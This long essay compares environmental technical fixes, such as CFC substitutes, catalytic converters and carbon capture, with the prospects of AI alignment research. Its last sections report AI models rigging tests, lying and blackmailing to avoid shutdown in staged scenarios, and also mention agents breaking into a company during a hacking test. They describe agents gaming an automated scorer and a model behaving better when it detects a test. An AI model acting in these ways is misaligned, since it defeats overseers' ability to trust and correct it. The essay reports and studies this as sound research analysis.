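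Electronics companies had used a CFC to clean circuit boards and told regulators they could hardly do without it. Faced with a deadline, they found that water or a cleaner made from citrus peel worked, and some redesigned their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. In his detailed history of the ozone negotiations, Edward Parson stresses the role of the expert panels that collected such discoveries from industry and reported them to governments. Each round of cuts therefore produced the information that negotiators needed for the next.

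### Replacing the replacements

The first large group of substitutes were the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). Their molecules contain hydrogen, so they break down more easily in the lower atmosphere and less of their chlorine reaches the ozone layer. Governments treated them as a stopgap and added them to the treaty in 1992, with a much later phase-out date.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) came next. They contain no chlorine, so they do almost no harm to ozone, but like CFCs they trap heat. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the Earth about 1,500 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. CFC-12, which HFC-134a replaced in refrigerators and cars, warms it more than 10,000 times as much. The switch therefore reduced the warming from each kilogram emitted, but HFC emissions grew as the world kept adding cooling equipment.

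In October 2016, governments extended the protocol to HFCs through the Kigali Amendment. They are to cut HFC consumption by 80 per cent by 2047, which could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). At the present pace of 0.27°C per decade, that is nearly two decades of warming. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all members met their first targets.

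According to the same briefing, changing refrigerants will not be enough, because demand for air conditioning and heat pumps is growing so fast. Companies will also have to make equipment that uses less electricity and leaks less, and builders will have to design buildings that need less cooling. Funding has also fallen. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–29, down from $965 million in the previous three-year package. Of the $695 million, $335 million was left over from earlier years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the fund for 2027–29.

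### The return of CFC-11

Governments had agreed to end CFC production everywhere by 2010, apart from a few exemptions, and according to the reported figures they had done so. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, which factories had used to make foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or about 25 per cent, since 2012.

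They found this without inspecting a single factory. Monitoring stations far from industry measure how much CFC-11 the air holds, and scientists know how quickly sunlight in the stratosphere destroys it. If $B$ is the total amount in the air, $\tau$ the average time a molecule survives and $E$ the yearly emissions, then

$$E = \Delta B + \frac{B}{\tau},$$

where $\Delta B$ is the change in the total over a year. In round numbers, the air held 5.5 million tonnes, and a molecule survives for about 55 years, so about 100,000 tonnes should disappear each year. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes, someone must have released 55,000. If it then starts to fall by only 32,000 tonnes a year, emissions have risen to 68,000. Some CFC-11 leaks out of old insulation, but old insulation should leak less each year. The slower decline therefore pointed to new production.

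The difference in CFC-11 levels between the two hemispheres and the mix of pollutants reaching a station in Hawaii suggested a source in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency then questioned Chinese foam makers, and companies in several provinces admitted that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chinese authorities raided factories and tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

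Cheating was still profitable three decades after the treaty, even though substitutes were available. It stopped because scientists could trace the gas to the cheaters. They could not locate the source of the rest of the increase in emissions, partly because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring station nearby. Governments discussed new stations at their November 2026 meeting but could not agree on terms for the host countries and adopted no decision. Existing monitoring is also shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

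A similar gap has opened for HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make one of the HCFCs. Air measurements show more of it than countries report. Governments responded in November by encouraging members to share measurements voluntarily and asking their scientific panel for more analysis.

### When the ozone layer will recover

The chlorine already in the stratosphere will take decades to clear. The level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked in about 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If present policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

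Those dates come from the 2022 edition of the assessment that scientists prepare every four years for the treaty's members. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, and only the executive summary is out so far. In November 2026 American scientists still expected recovery later this century.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend, because the weather varies so much. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributes to an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, estimates that with the chlorine levels of 2000 it would have been larger by 1 to 2 million square miles, or 10 to 20 per cent of its average area. *Fingerprinting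 the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the weather by comparing the pattern of ozone change across months and altitudes with the pattern that models predict from falling chlorine. It concludes that natural variation alone could not explain the recovery.

An exemption in the treaty could slow the recovery. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other products. Negotiators assumed that this use would decline and that only 0.5 per cent of the chemicals would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that the use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. On those figures, emissions are about nineteen times what they would have been if use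 had stayed at its 2000 level and 0.5 per cent had escaped.

According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), Reimann and colleagues calculate that this would delay recovery at middle latitudes by seven years, until about 2073. The magazine also gives WMO's date of 2040, but a seven-year delay ending in 2073 implies an original date of 2066, so the two dates must refer to different kinds of recovery. The later date probably marks when chlorine and bromine return to their 1980 levels. Ozone itself can recover sooner outside the poles because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

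### What AI shares with CFCs

Fewer than twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to persuade and watch. The most capable AI systems also come from a few companies. AI is harder to contain in one respect, because anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost, while a rival CFC maker had to build a factory.

Du Pont had much less at stake commercially than AI companies do. It could give up a product that brought in 2 per cent of its sales, and could sell the replacement to the same customers. AI models are the main business of companies such as Anthropic, which would have to close if they gave them up. A closer parallel would be a safer model that does the same work, which a company could sell as Du Pont sold HFC-134a. Customers have some reason to prefer such a model, since they want systems that do what they ask. But in 1981 being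 safer was not enough to sell a refrigerant, because CFCs were legal and cheaper and the damage fell mostly on people other than the buyer. Safer AI could meet the same obstacle if it costs more or works less well.

Chemists also knew which elements to leave out. A molecule without chlorine or bromine does almost no damage to ozone, and they could tell this from its formula before anyone built a factory. AI developers don't know what to leave out in the same way. Air measurements would not show that an AI company had quietly dropped a safety measure, and AI developers have no equivalent form of monitoring.

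Ozone loss built up over decades, and it reverses slowly once emissions fall. Governments therefore had time to see that the treaty they signed in 1987 was too weak and to strengthen it in 1990 and 1992. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control might not leave time for a second attempt.

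## How often have promised technical fixes for environmental hazards arrived?

CFC substitutes and cheap solar panels are well-known successes, but they do not show how often such promises come true. Estimating that rate takes a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. A case belongs in the class if someone promised an engineered measure that would remove a hazard while people carried on with the activity behind it. Memory is a poor source of cases, because people remember triumphs and scandals better than quietly cancelled projects. Lists that people drew up before they knew the outcome, or for some other purpose, are safer. Three are useful here: the forecasts that a leading advocate of technical fixes made in 1966, a set of regulations whose predicted and actual costs economists could compare, and a count of carbon capture projects that includes the abandoned ones. Nuclear waste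 and some chemical substitutes are worth adding, though they are famous cases and so less representative.

### Weinberg's forecasts

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) argues that a social problem exists because many people each behave in a harmful way, and that solving it means persuading all of them to change, which is slow and often fails. A technical problem needs far fewer decisions. Weinberg's example is atomic energy, where organising the work was comparatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue it. Weinberg concludes that governments should look for devices that remove or at least shrink a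 social problem without anyone having to change their attitudes.

Weinberg's main environmental example was the water shortage in Southern California. Reformers wanted people to use less water, but Weinberg preferred to desalinate seawater with nuclear power so that people could keep their lawns and swimming pools. He had "little doubt" that huge nuclear desalination plants would appear on dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and he expected the water to eventually be cheap enough for farming, at under ten cents per thousand gallons. He also expected very cheap nuclear power to run electric cars, ending exhaust pollution.

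Huge desalination plants appeared on dry coasts within that time, notably in Saudi Arabia, but almost all of them ran on oil and gas rather than nuclear power. One large exception operated on the Caspian coast of Kazakhstan from 1973 to 1999. The cheapest new plants sell water for roughly $1.50 per thousand gallons, while Weinberg's ten cents would be about $1 in today's money. Electric cars took about half a century and arrived because batteries became cheap. Both of his forecasts failed because they assumed very cheap nuclear energy, so they amount to one miss.

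Weinberg conceded to his critics that technical fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and often replace one problem with another. He wrote that technology could buy time but would never replace social reform. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), he was guarded about technical fixes when writing for social scientists and optimistic when addressing engineering graduates.

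### Limits that no product could meet

Cars did become much cleaner, but their makers had little choice. In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that cars of the 1975 model year emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 cars. No car on sale could do that. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define technology forcing as setting a standard that existing technology cannot meet. Companies may choose how to meet it.

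The industry objected. In 1969 Chrysler's director of emission control had told fellow engineers that the job was done and that further cuts would cost the country $10 billion, according to *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016). General Motors complained that Congress had in effect moved the government's 1980 goals up to 1975.

Car makers met the limits with the catalytic converter. Exhaust passes over a thin coating of metals such as platinum, which speeds up the reactions that turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Later versions also split nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, into nitrogen and oxygen. By 1973 the car makers had working prototypes, but they all told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that catalysts were not ready for use on all new cars.

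William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, could have required converters on every new car at once or given the industry another year. His decision, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), took a middle course. He set limits for California that he expected would put a converter on every new passenger car there, about a tenth of national sales. Elsewhere he set looser limits that most models could meet without one. He feared that starting across the whole industry at once would lead to faulty parts and stopped production lines, and he wanted the companies to learn on a smaller scale first.

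Most new American cars had converters in 1975 anyway, but the government postponed the full limits. Those for unburned fuel and carbon monoxide took effect in 1980 and 1981, about when General Motors said the government had originally wanted them. The nitrogen oxide limit took longer to tighten, falling from 3.1 grams per mile in 1975 to 1 gram in 1981 and 0.07 grams from 2004, a cut of about 98 per cent. New cars are now 99 per cent cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

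The catalytic converter does nothing about climate change. Carbon monoxide and unburned fuel come from incomplete burning, so engineers could finish burning them in the exhaust pipe. But complete burning produces carbon dioxide. Johnson points out that no catalyst can remove it and that a car produces far too much of it to capture.

Catalytic converters need unleaded petrol, because lead coats the catalyst and stops it working. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* recounts that in 1974 the EPA introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol in new cars with converters. Refiners had added lead since the 1920s as a cheap way to stop engines knocking, but they already knew more expensive ways to do it, so the rules did not force an invention.

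Sulphur scrubbers came from the same law. They spray the smoke from a coal plant with a slurry, usually of limestone, that reacts with sulphur dioxide, a gas that causes acid rain. A London power station had washed its smoke in the 1930s, but the American units of the early 1970s kept breaking down. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that states could set limits even if no feasible technology yet existed to meet them. Congress tightened the rules for new plants in 1977, and scrubbers that removed about 90 per cent of the sulphur became commercially viable around 1980.

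A mandate does not guarantee that a technology will arrive quickly. Gerard and Lave compare the 1970 limits on car emissions with a 1969 federal mandate for airbags and argue that how regulators carried out each policy strongly affected the technology. Regulators delayed and rewrote the airbag rule for years, and airbags became standard in American cars only in the 1990s.

### What the rules were supposed to cost

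Forecasts of what a rule will cost are frequently too high, but not as consistently as environmentalists often claim when companies say a rule will ruin them. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' forecasts with later estimates of what firms spent. Of 28 rules, the forecast of total cost was too high for 14 and too low for 3. Some of the overestimates arose because the rules achieved less than regulators had expected. Federal regulators' forecasts of the cost of each unit of pollution avoided were too low about as often as too high.

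The working paper *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999) covers 25 rules. To choose them, the researchers asked more than fifty experts for candidates and kept those with both an official forecast and a detailed later study. Eight of the 25 used economic incentives such as tradable permits, which few regulations use but economists like to study. Regulators had overestimated the costs of seven of those eight, so the sample may over-represent rules that cost less than forecast. It does not include the 1970 car standards.

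| Rule | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting lead in petrol (1985) | About $600 million a year | No full study; probably as forecast or lower |
| Sulphur dioxide, first phase (1990) | $450–860 million a year | $726–832 million a year |
| California's low-emission cars | $170 a car in 1990; industry estimate of $788 in 1994 | $83 a car in 1998 |
| Lead in workplace air (1978) | $150 million in equipment | $20 million by 1994 |

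Comparisons of forecast and actual costs can mislead, as they did for sulphur. Advocates compared an industry forecast of up to $1,500 a tonne with permit prices of about $150. A fairer comparison, according to an economist whom Harrington and his colleagues cite, is between a forecast of $250 and a price of $125. Scrubbers did work better than expected, removing about 95 per cent of the sulphur rather than the forecast 80 to 85 per cent. But much of the saving came from railway deregulation, which made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from the western states.

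The workplace lead rule cost little because companies relied on respirators rather than the cleaner processes that regulators had expected smelters to adopt. The only American smelter to use one of these processes went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another process remained "on the horizon". The respirators protected workers but left the hazard in place, and in 1994 the air still contained more lead than the rule allowed. Similarly, three steel companies spent $5–7 million on a rule about coke oven fumes that should have cost them $91 million, largely because they did not fully comply.

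Cost forecasts for the converter itself are harder to check. A report for the California Air Resources Board found that the costs were significant but that car prices did not seem to reflect them fully. It also found that the standards had only a minor effect on total sales.

### Carbon capture and nuclear waste

Carbon capture and storage works. Since 1996 the Norwegian oil company now called Equinor has separated carbon dioxide from the natural gas of its Sleipner field and pumped close to a million tonnes a year under the North Sea. Norway's tax on offshore emissions, in place since 1991, gave it a reason to do so. In 2008 the G8, a group of large industrial economies, set a target for launching large demonstration projects. *Carbon capture and storage at the end of a lost decade* (Martin-Roberts et al., 2021) describes a roll-out slower than anticipated. By the mid-2020s the world's plants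 could capture roughly 50 to 60 million tonnes a year, less than 0.2 per cent of fossil emissions. Many of these plants process natural gas, where capture is among the easiest.

Wang, Akimoto and Nemet (2021) followed 263 carbon capture projects undertaken between 1995 and 2018, most of which failed. They estimated that each extra million tonnes of yearly capacity raised the risk of a project being terminated or put on hold by nearly 50 per cent. If that effect compounds, a plant designed for three million tonnes a year runs about 2.25 times the risk of a plant designed for one million. Companies need large plants to bring costs down, but larger plants are more likely to be stopped. For American attempts to commercialise the technology, UC San Diego's *Why Commercialization of Carbon Capture and Sequestration has Failed* (2021) gives a failure rate of 80 per cent and lists the credibility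 of government incentives as a key reason.

Petra Nova, a carbon capture plant at a Texas coal station, relied on the price of oil for its revenue, because its owners sold the carbon dioxide to push more oil out of an ageing field. They mothballed the plant when the oil price crashed in 2020, and it restarted in 2023, after the price had recovered. Before the shutdown it had captured 16 per cent less carbon than planned, at about $60 a tonne. *Failing Toward Success* (2020), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours public support for innovation, still calls the plant a success because engineers learned from it. That is a reasonable standard for a demonstration, but hardly any demonstration could fail to meet it.

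These figures count projects rather than technologies, and many of the projects were cancelled before construction began. They are better evidence about economics and policy than about whether the chemistry works. Coal plants fitted sulphur scrubbers because the law limited sulphur emissions, but in most countries releasing carbon dioxide costs a company much less than capturing it.

Nuclear waste has had both a planned disposal method and a legal deadline for collection. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and since the 1950s the favoured plan has been to bury it in stable rock. Weinberg's laboratory tested the idea in a Kansas salt mine in the 1960s. The government chose the mine in 1970 but abandoned it two years later, partly because old boreholes could have let water in. In 1982 Congress required the Department of Energy to start taking spent fuel from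 power companies by 31 January 1998, but the department has never done so. In 1987 Congress narrowed the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which fought the plan until the federal government stopped funding it around 2010. About 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel are now stored at power stations and other sites, and the government has paid the companies more than $10 billion in damages.

Permanent disposal is possible. Since 1999 the United States has buried some military nuclear waste in salt in New Mexico, and Finland has dug a repository for spent fuel in granite with the host town's consent. In 1983 the Finnish government set a target of about 2020 for opening the repository, but it had not yet taken any fuel by the end of 2025.

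### Fixes that brought a new hazard

Regrettable substitution means replacing a harmful substance with another that turns out to be harmful too. The petrol additive MTBE is a clear case. Some refiners began adding it in 1979 because, as lead was removed from petrol, they needed another way to stop engines knocking. In 1990 Congress required cleaner-burning petrol containing extra oxygen in the smoggiest cities, and MTBE was a cheap way to supply it. It cut air pollution, but it dissolves easily in water, and leaking petrol tanks let it contaminate water supplies. In 1996 Santa Monica in California had to close wells that supplied about half its water. California banned the additive from 2004, and refiners across the country largely stopped using it in 2006.

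MTBE was known to dissolve easily in water, but regulators were trying to reduce air pollution and paid too little attention to what the additive would do in groundwater.

PFOA, a chemical that Du Pont used to make non-stick coatings, persists in the body and may cause cancer. The main manufacturers phased it out by 2015 under a 2006 agreement with the EPA. Du Pont's replacement, GenX, leaves the body faster but also persists in the environment, and scientists found it in drinking water downstream from a factory in North Carolina. In 2021 the EPA concluded that GenX could harm the liver at very low doses. It is less surprising that the two chemicals have similar problems because they are chemically similar and were chosen to do the same job in the same process.

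Pesticides offer two more examples, both in Harrington and colleagues' sample. The EPA banned dinoseb in 1986 and expected the ban to cost peanut farmers about $70 million in its first year. It then let them use paraquat, which was more cost-effective and saved them around $400,000 a year. However, paraquat also damages the environment. When the agency tried to end the use of aldicarb, the substitutes controlled potato pests so poorly that a virus spread, and the agency allowed aldicarb again in some places.

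Some feared side effects of technical fixes did not occur. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported that EPA scientists in the mid-1970s worried that catalytic converters gave off a sulphuric acid mist. General Motors then drove several hundred cars round a test track and measured far less acid than the models had predicted.

### Three rules for technical fixes

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who study science policy and the economics of innovation, proposed three rules in *Nature* in 2008 for telling which problems a technical fix can solve. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* presents the rules as a guide to where governments should invest. According to Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes*, the *Nature* article mainly contrasts vaccinating children with teaching them to read. Researchers have studied both at length, but their work has improved vaccination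 far more than the teaching of reading.

**The technology itself must largely produce the result, with little dependence on who uses it or where.** A vaccine works in almost any child, whoever gives the injection, whereas a reading method's success depends on the teacher, the school and the home. Alignment research could meet this condition, because good tendencies would be stored in a model's parameters and so be present in every copy, whoever ran it. But anyone who obtains the parameters can train the model further and may undo the work. Aligning a model with its user's intentions also gives no protection against a user who intends harm. And unlike the chemists who replaced CFCs, developers do not yet know what to leave out to remove the hazard.

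**People must be able to judge a fix's effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.** Doctors count cases of measles, and regulators measured car emissions in grams per mile. Alignment meets this condition for everyday faults, because developers can count how often a model flatters a user or fakes a test result and see whether a new training method makes it rarer. They cannot count cases of the catastrophe that people fear most, because it has not happened. Even a clear measurement can be cheated. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to switch on their full pollution controls only when the software detected the conditions of an official test. Burying spent nuclear fuel also meets the condition poorly. In 2004 an American court threw out a safety standard for Yucca Mountain that covered only 10,000 years, and the EPA replaced it with one covering a million years, a period over which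 no one can check the results.

**Research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists.** Vaccine researchers could build on a practice that had worked against smallpox. AI developers share a core method, which is to train models on human judgements and scored tasks, and an improvement that one company publishes can spread to the others. The forty or so known measures that Shlegeris has in mind would also count as part of this core. But the core produces faults as well as improvements, because training reinforces whatever the scores reward. It also relies on people's ability to judge the answers, which they may lose as the work gets harder. If so, the method would stop working when developers need it most, even if they had improved it.

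I would say alignment passes these rules for the faults that users notice and remains an open question for the rest, but the rules themselves deserve some doubt. Carbon capture satisfies all three. A capture plant works wherever it is built, anyone can weigh the carbon dioxide, and engineers patented the basic chemical process in 1930. The rules cover whether a fix can work, but not whether anybody will pay for it. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz therefore propose using them to screen technologies within a wider process of choice and policy-making.

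### Does a base rate carry over?

Of eight promised technologies, four arrived (catalytic converters, unleaded petrol, scrubbers and CFC substitutes) and four are late or missing (nuclear desalination, cleaner lead smelting, carbon capture and the disposal of spent fuel). The eight are not a random sample, and even if they were, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 16 to 84 per cent. The even split also depends on which technologies are counted and how. Adding solar power makes it five out of nine, and counting each carbon capture project separately would push the rate far below half. This record is therefore not a sound basis for estimating alignment's chances numerically.

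The pattern of binding rules is a little more informative. All four successes spread under a legal limit or ban. For converters, the limit came before any product could meet it. For CFCs, governments acted when companies had candidate molecules but few finished products, and for petrol, the technique already existed. Of the four disappointments, smelting and spent fuel also had binding rules, while desalination and carbon capture mostly did not. So a rule has usually come first when a fix has spread, but having a rule has not guaranteed that a fix would spread. Solar power is an exception, because governments helped it mainly by subsidising buyers. Harrington and colleagues' sample cannot show whether rules are necessary, because it contains only regulations.

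Alignment has one advantage over carbon capture. Customers want models that do what they ask, so they will pay for part of the work even if no law requires it. Preventing a rare disaster looks more like carbon capture, because customers have less reason to pay for it.

Technology-forcing also needs a measurable quantity to limit. Congress could limit cars to 0.41 grams of unburned fuel per mile without knowing how anyone would achieve it, because inspectors could measure a car's emissions on a test bench. A government could require AI companies to run particular tests or follow particular procedures, but there is no agreed unit for capping the chance that a system escapes its developers' control.

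Waiting for such a unit has its own drawback. The technology scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that when a technology is easy to change, people cannot foresee the need to change it, and that by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. Johnson thinks Collingridge exaggerated, since regulators reshaped the car after Americans had been driving it for half a century. But that took three decades, and the deadlines car makers missed did not ruin the project.

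## What would alignment research have to achieve, and how far has it got?

The 1970 limits on car exhaust defined success in grams per mile, whereas people who talk about solving alignment can mean at least three different things. The least demanding is that today's AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. A more demanding one is that an AI system can do alignment research well enough for people to trust its findings. The most demanding is that people can safely build and use a superintelligent system, meaning one far better than any human expert at almost every intellectual task. Much of the disagreement about progress comes from mixing these standards, because most of the good news concerns today's systems and most of the bad news concerns superintelligent ones.

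### What counts as solving it

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from two goals. The first is to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet, with people sidelined or dead. The second is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as faster progress in medicine. He defines the alignment problem as solved if people achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to put their main abilities to good use.

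People could also stay safe without solving alignment. They could avoid the problem by never building superintelligent agents, or handle it by building them but using them only under tight restrictions or for a few tasks, such as mathematics. Carlsmith calls an outcome that is safe but gives up the main benefits a "costly non-failure", and he thinks people should accept it if they have to.

Carlsmith's definition does not require a method that works for ever more capable systems, or one that slows careful developers so little that they can keep pace with reckless ones. The system also need not fully share human values. Carlsmith expects a safe superintelligent system to help with the remaining problems, or to tell people that it cannot find a safe way to go further. But one company could meet his definition while a competitor's system was already out of control.

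In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, accepts that a system much cleverer than people might be extremely hard to align. But he argues that developers need only build a model to do that work, one that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. The model would work at a human level in a field its overseers know well, so they could read and check its work. And if people are capable of working out how to align a superintelligence, a model of equal ability can do so too.

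That last step holds only if its condition is met. A researcher of human ability may fail at a problem beyond human ability, although thousands of copies working day and night could do far more work than the present field. Leike himself warns that automation could speed up the rest of AI research and leave little time to align much more capable systems. People would also need to know that they could trust the model before relying on its results, so the behaviour of present systems is relevant to the larger problem.

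### Better behaviour in 2025

Early in 2025 Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo at Anthropic. Companies were increasingly relying on reinforcement learning, and the resulting models behaved in worrying ways. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often rigged the tests its programs had to pass, and OpenAI's o3 frequently produced false statements. In staged scenarios, most of these early models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. By January 2026 he thought the memo had been too pessimistic.

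Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. One AI model receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, then talks to the model under test and tries to provoke bad behaviour. A third model scores the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, scored much better than the company's two May models, and Opus 4.5, released in November, scored better still. Leike rates OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about level with Opus 4.5. He also reports that blackmail and similar behaviour fell to almost nothing from Sonnet 4.5 onward, after his colleagues made some simple additions to the training.

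Leike, an Anthropic employee, is reporting on Anthropic's models with a measure that he calls very imperfect. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 prone to this, and Leike concludes that evaluation awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. He does not claim to know whether that holds for other companies' models. His account stops in January, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills.

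Other researchers became more optimistic at about the same time. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought present strategies would be enough. One reason for their optimism is that language models learn from human writing, so they start with a working grasp of ideas like honesty and harm. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could acquire such a grasp, because the most impressive systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Dalrymple's numbers are personal judgements, though, and 5 per cent is still a very large chance of extinction.

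### AI agents as alignment researchers

Leike's plan requires AI systems that can do useful alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this directly. They chose ten faults that public tests can already measure:

- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief
- obeying a harmful request that the user has disguised
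- following instructions hidden in a document
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time in small open models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the model. A separate program scored the outcome, and the agents shared their findings. The team repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

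The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}$$

If a model answers honestly in 40 per cent of cases before training and 85 per cent afterwards, the method has closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75 per cent of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which drops sharply if any one result is poor. Results of 80, 80 and 10 per cent average 57 per cent, but their geometric mean is 40 per cent. A zero on any test makes the whole score zero. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

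For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on an extra test that the agents did not know about. The methods chosen for further checks still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the fault in almost all of the conversational audits. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over. Good results therefore depended on people having already built several good tests for the same fault.

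Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven faults that the people addressed. For deception, Anthropic says that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people 20 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. People could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good, random variation in the scoring would typically put the highest score more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. The results are better evidence that agents can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour against $150 for a person, than that they have better ideas. Still, giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

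One experiment came closer to Leike's plan, because a slightly weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it found a set of about 2,400 examples that raised the model's audit score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Published training recipes for open models use hundreds of thousands of examples or more. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score, which covers only the ten faults, so the two versions of Opus may differ much more in other respects.

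A monitoring program flagged cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), none of which became a reported result. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. In others, it imitated the tests in its training data or disguised a forbidden step. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

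The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is a fair correction. The agents have nothing to work towards if a fault has no test, and nobody checked whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Two earlier projects had similar results. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one kind of disguised harmful request. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concerns the harder problem of supervising systems cleverer than people. Anthropic reports that its agents beat human researchers at a measurable proxy for that problem, training a strong model with supervision from only a weaker one. It has also found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions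 than single agents, which is a concern because automated alignment research would probably use many agents at once. All of this research comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and independent groups have not yet replicated it.

### Work that people cannot judge

The agents succeeded at problems where a computer could score the answer. Leike thinks the hard part is training models to do things that people can't follow. Researchers can still read what a model produces and judge whether it is good. Once they can't, developers will be optimizing a score that they can't inspect and don't fully trust. He says this problem is unsolved, and that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of correctness. He hopes to get around it by making more of alignment research measurable.

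Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that this will be enough. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Somebody has to decide what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one, and whether many imperfect results together justify releasing the next system. People often get such judgements wrong. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

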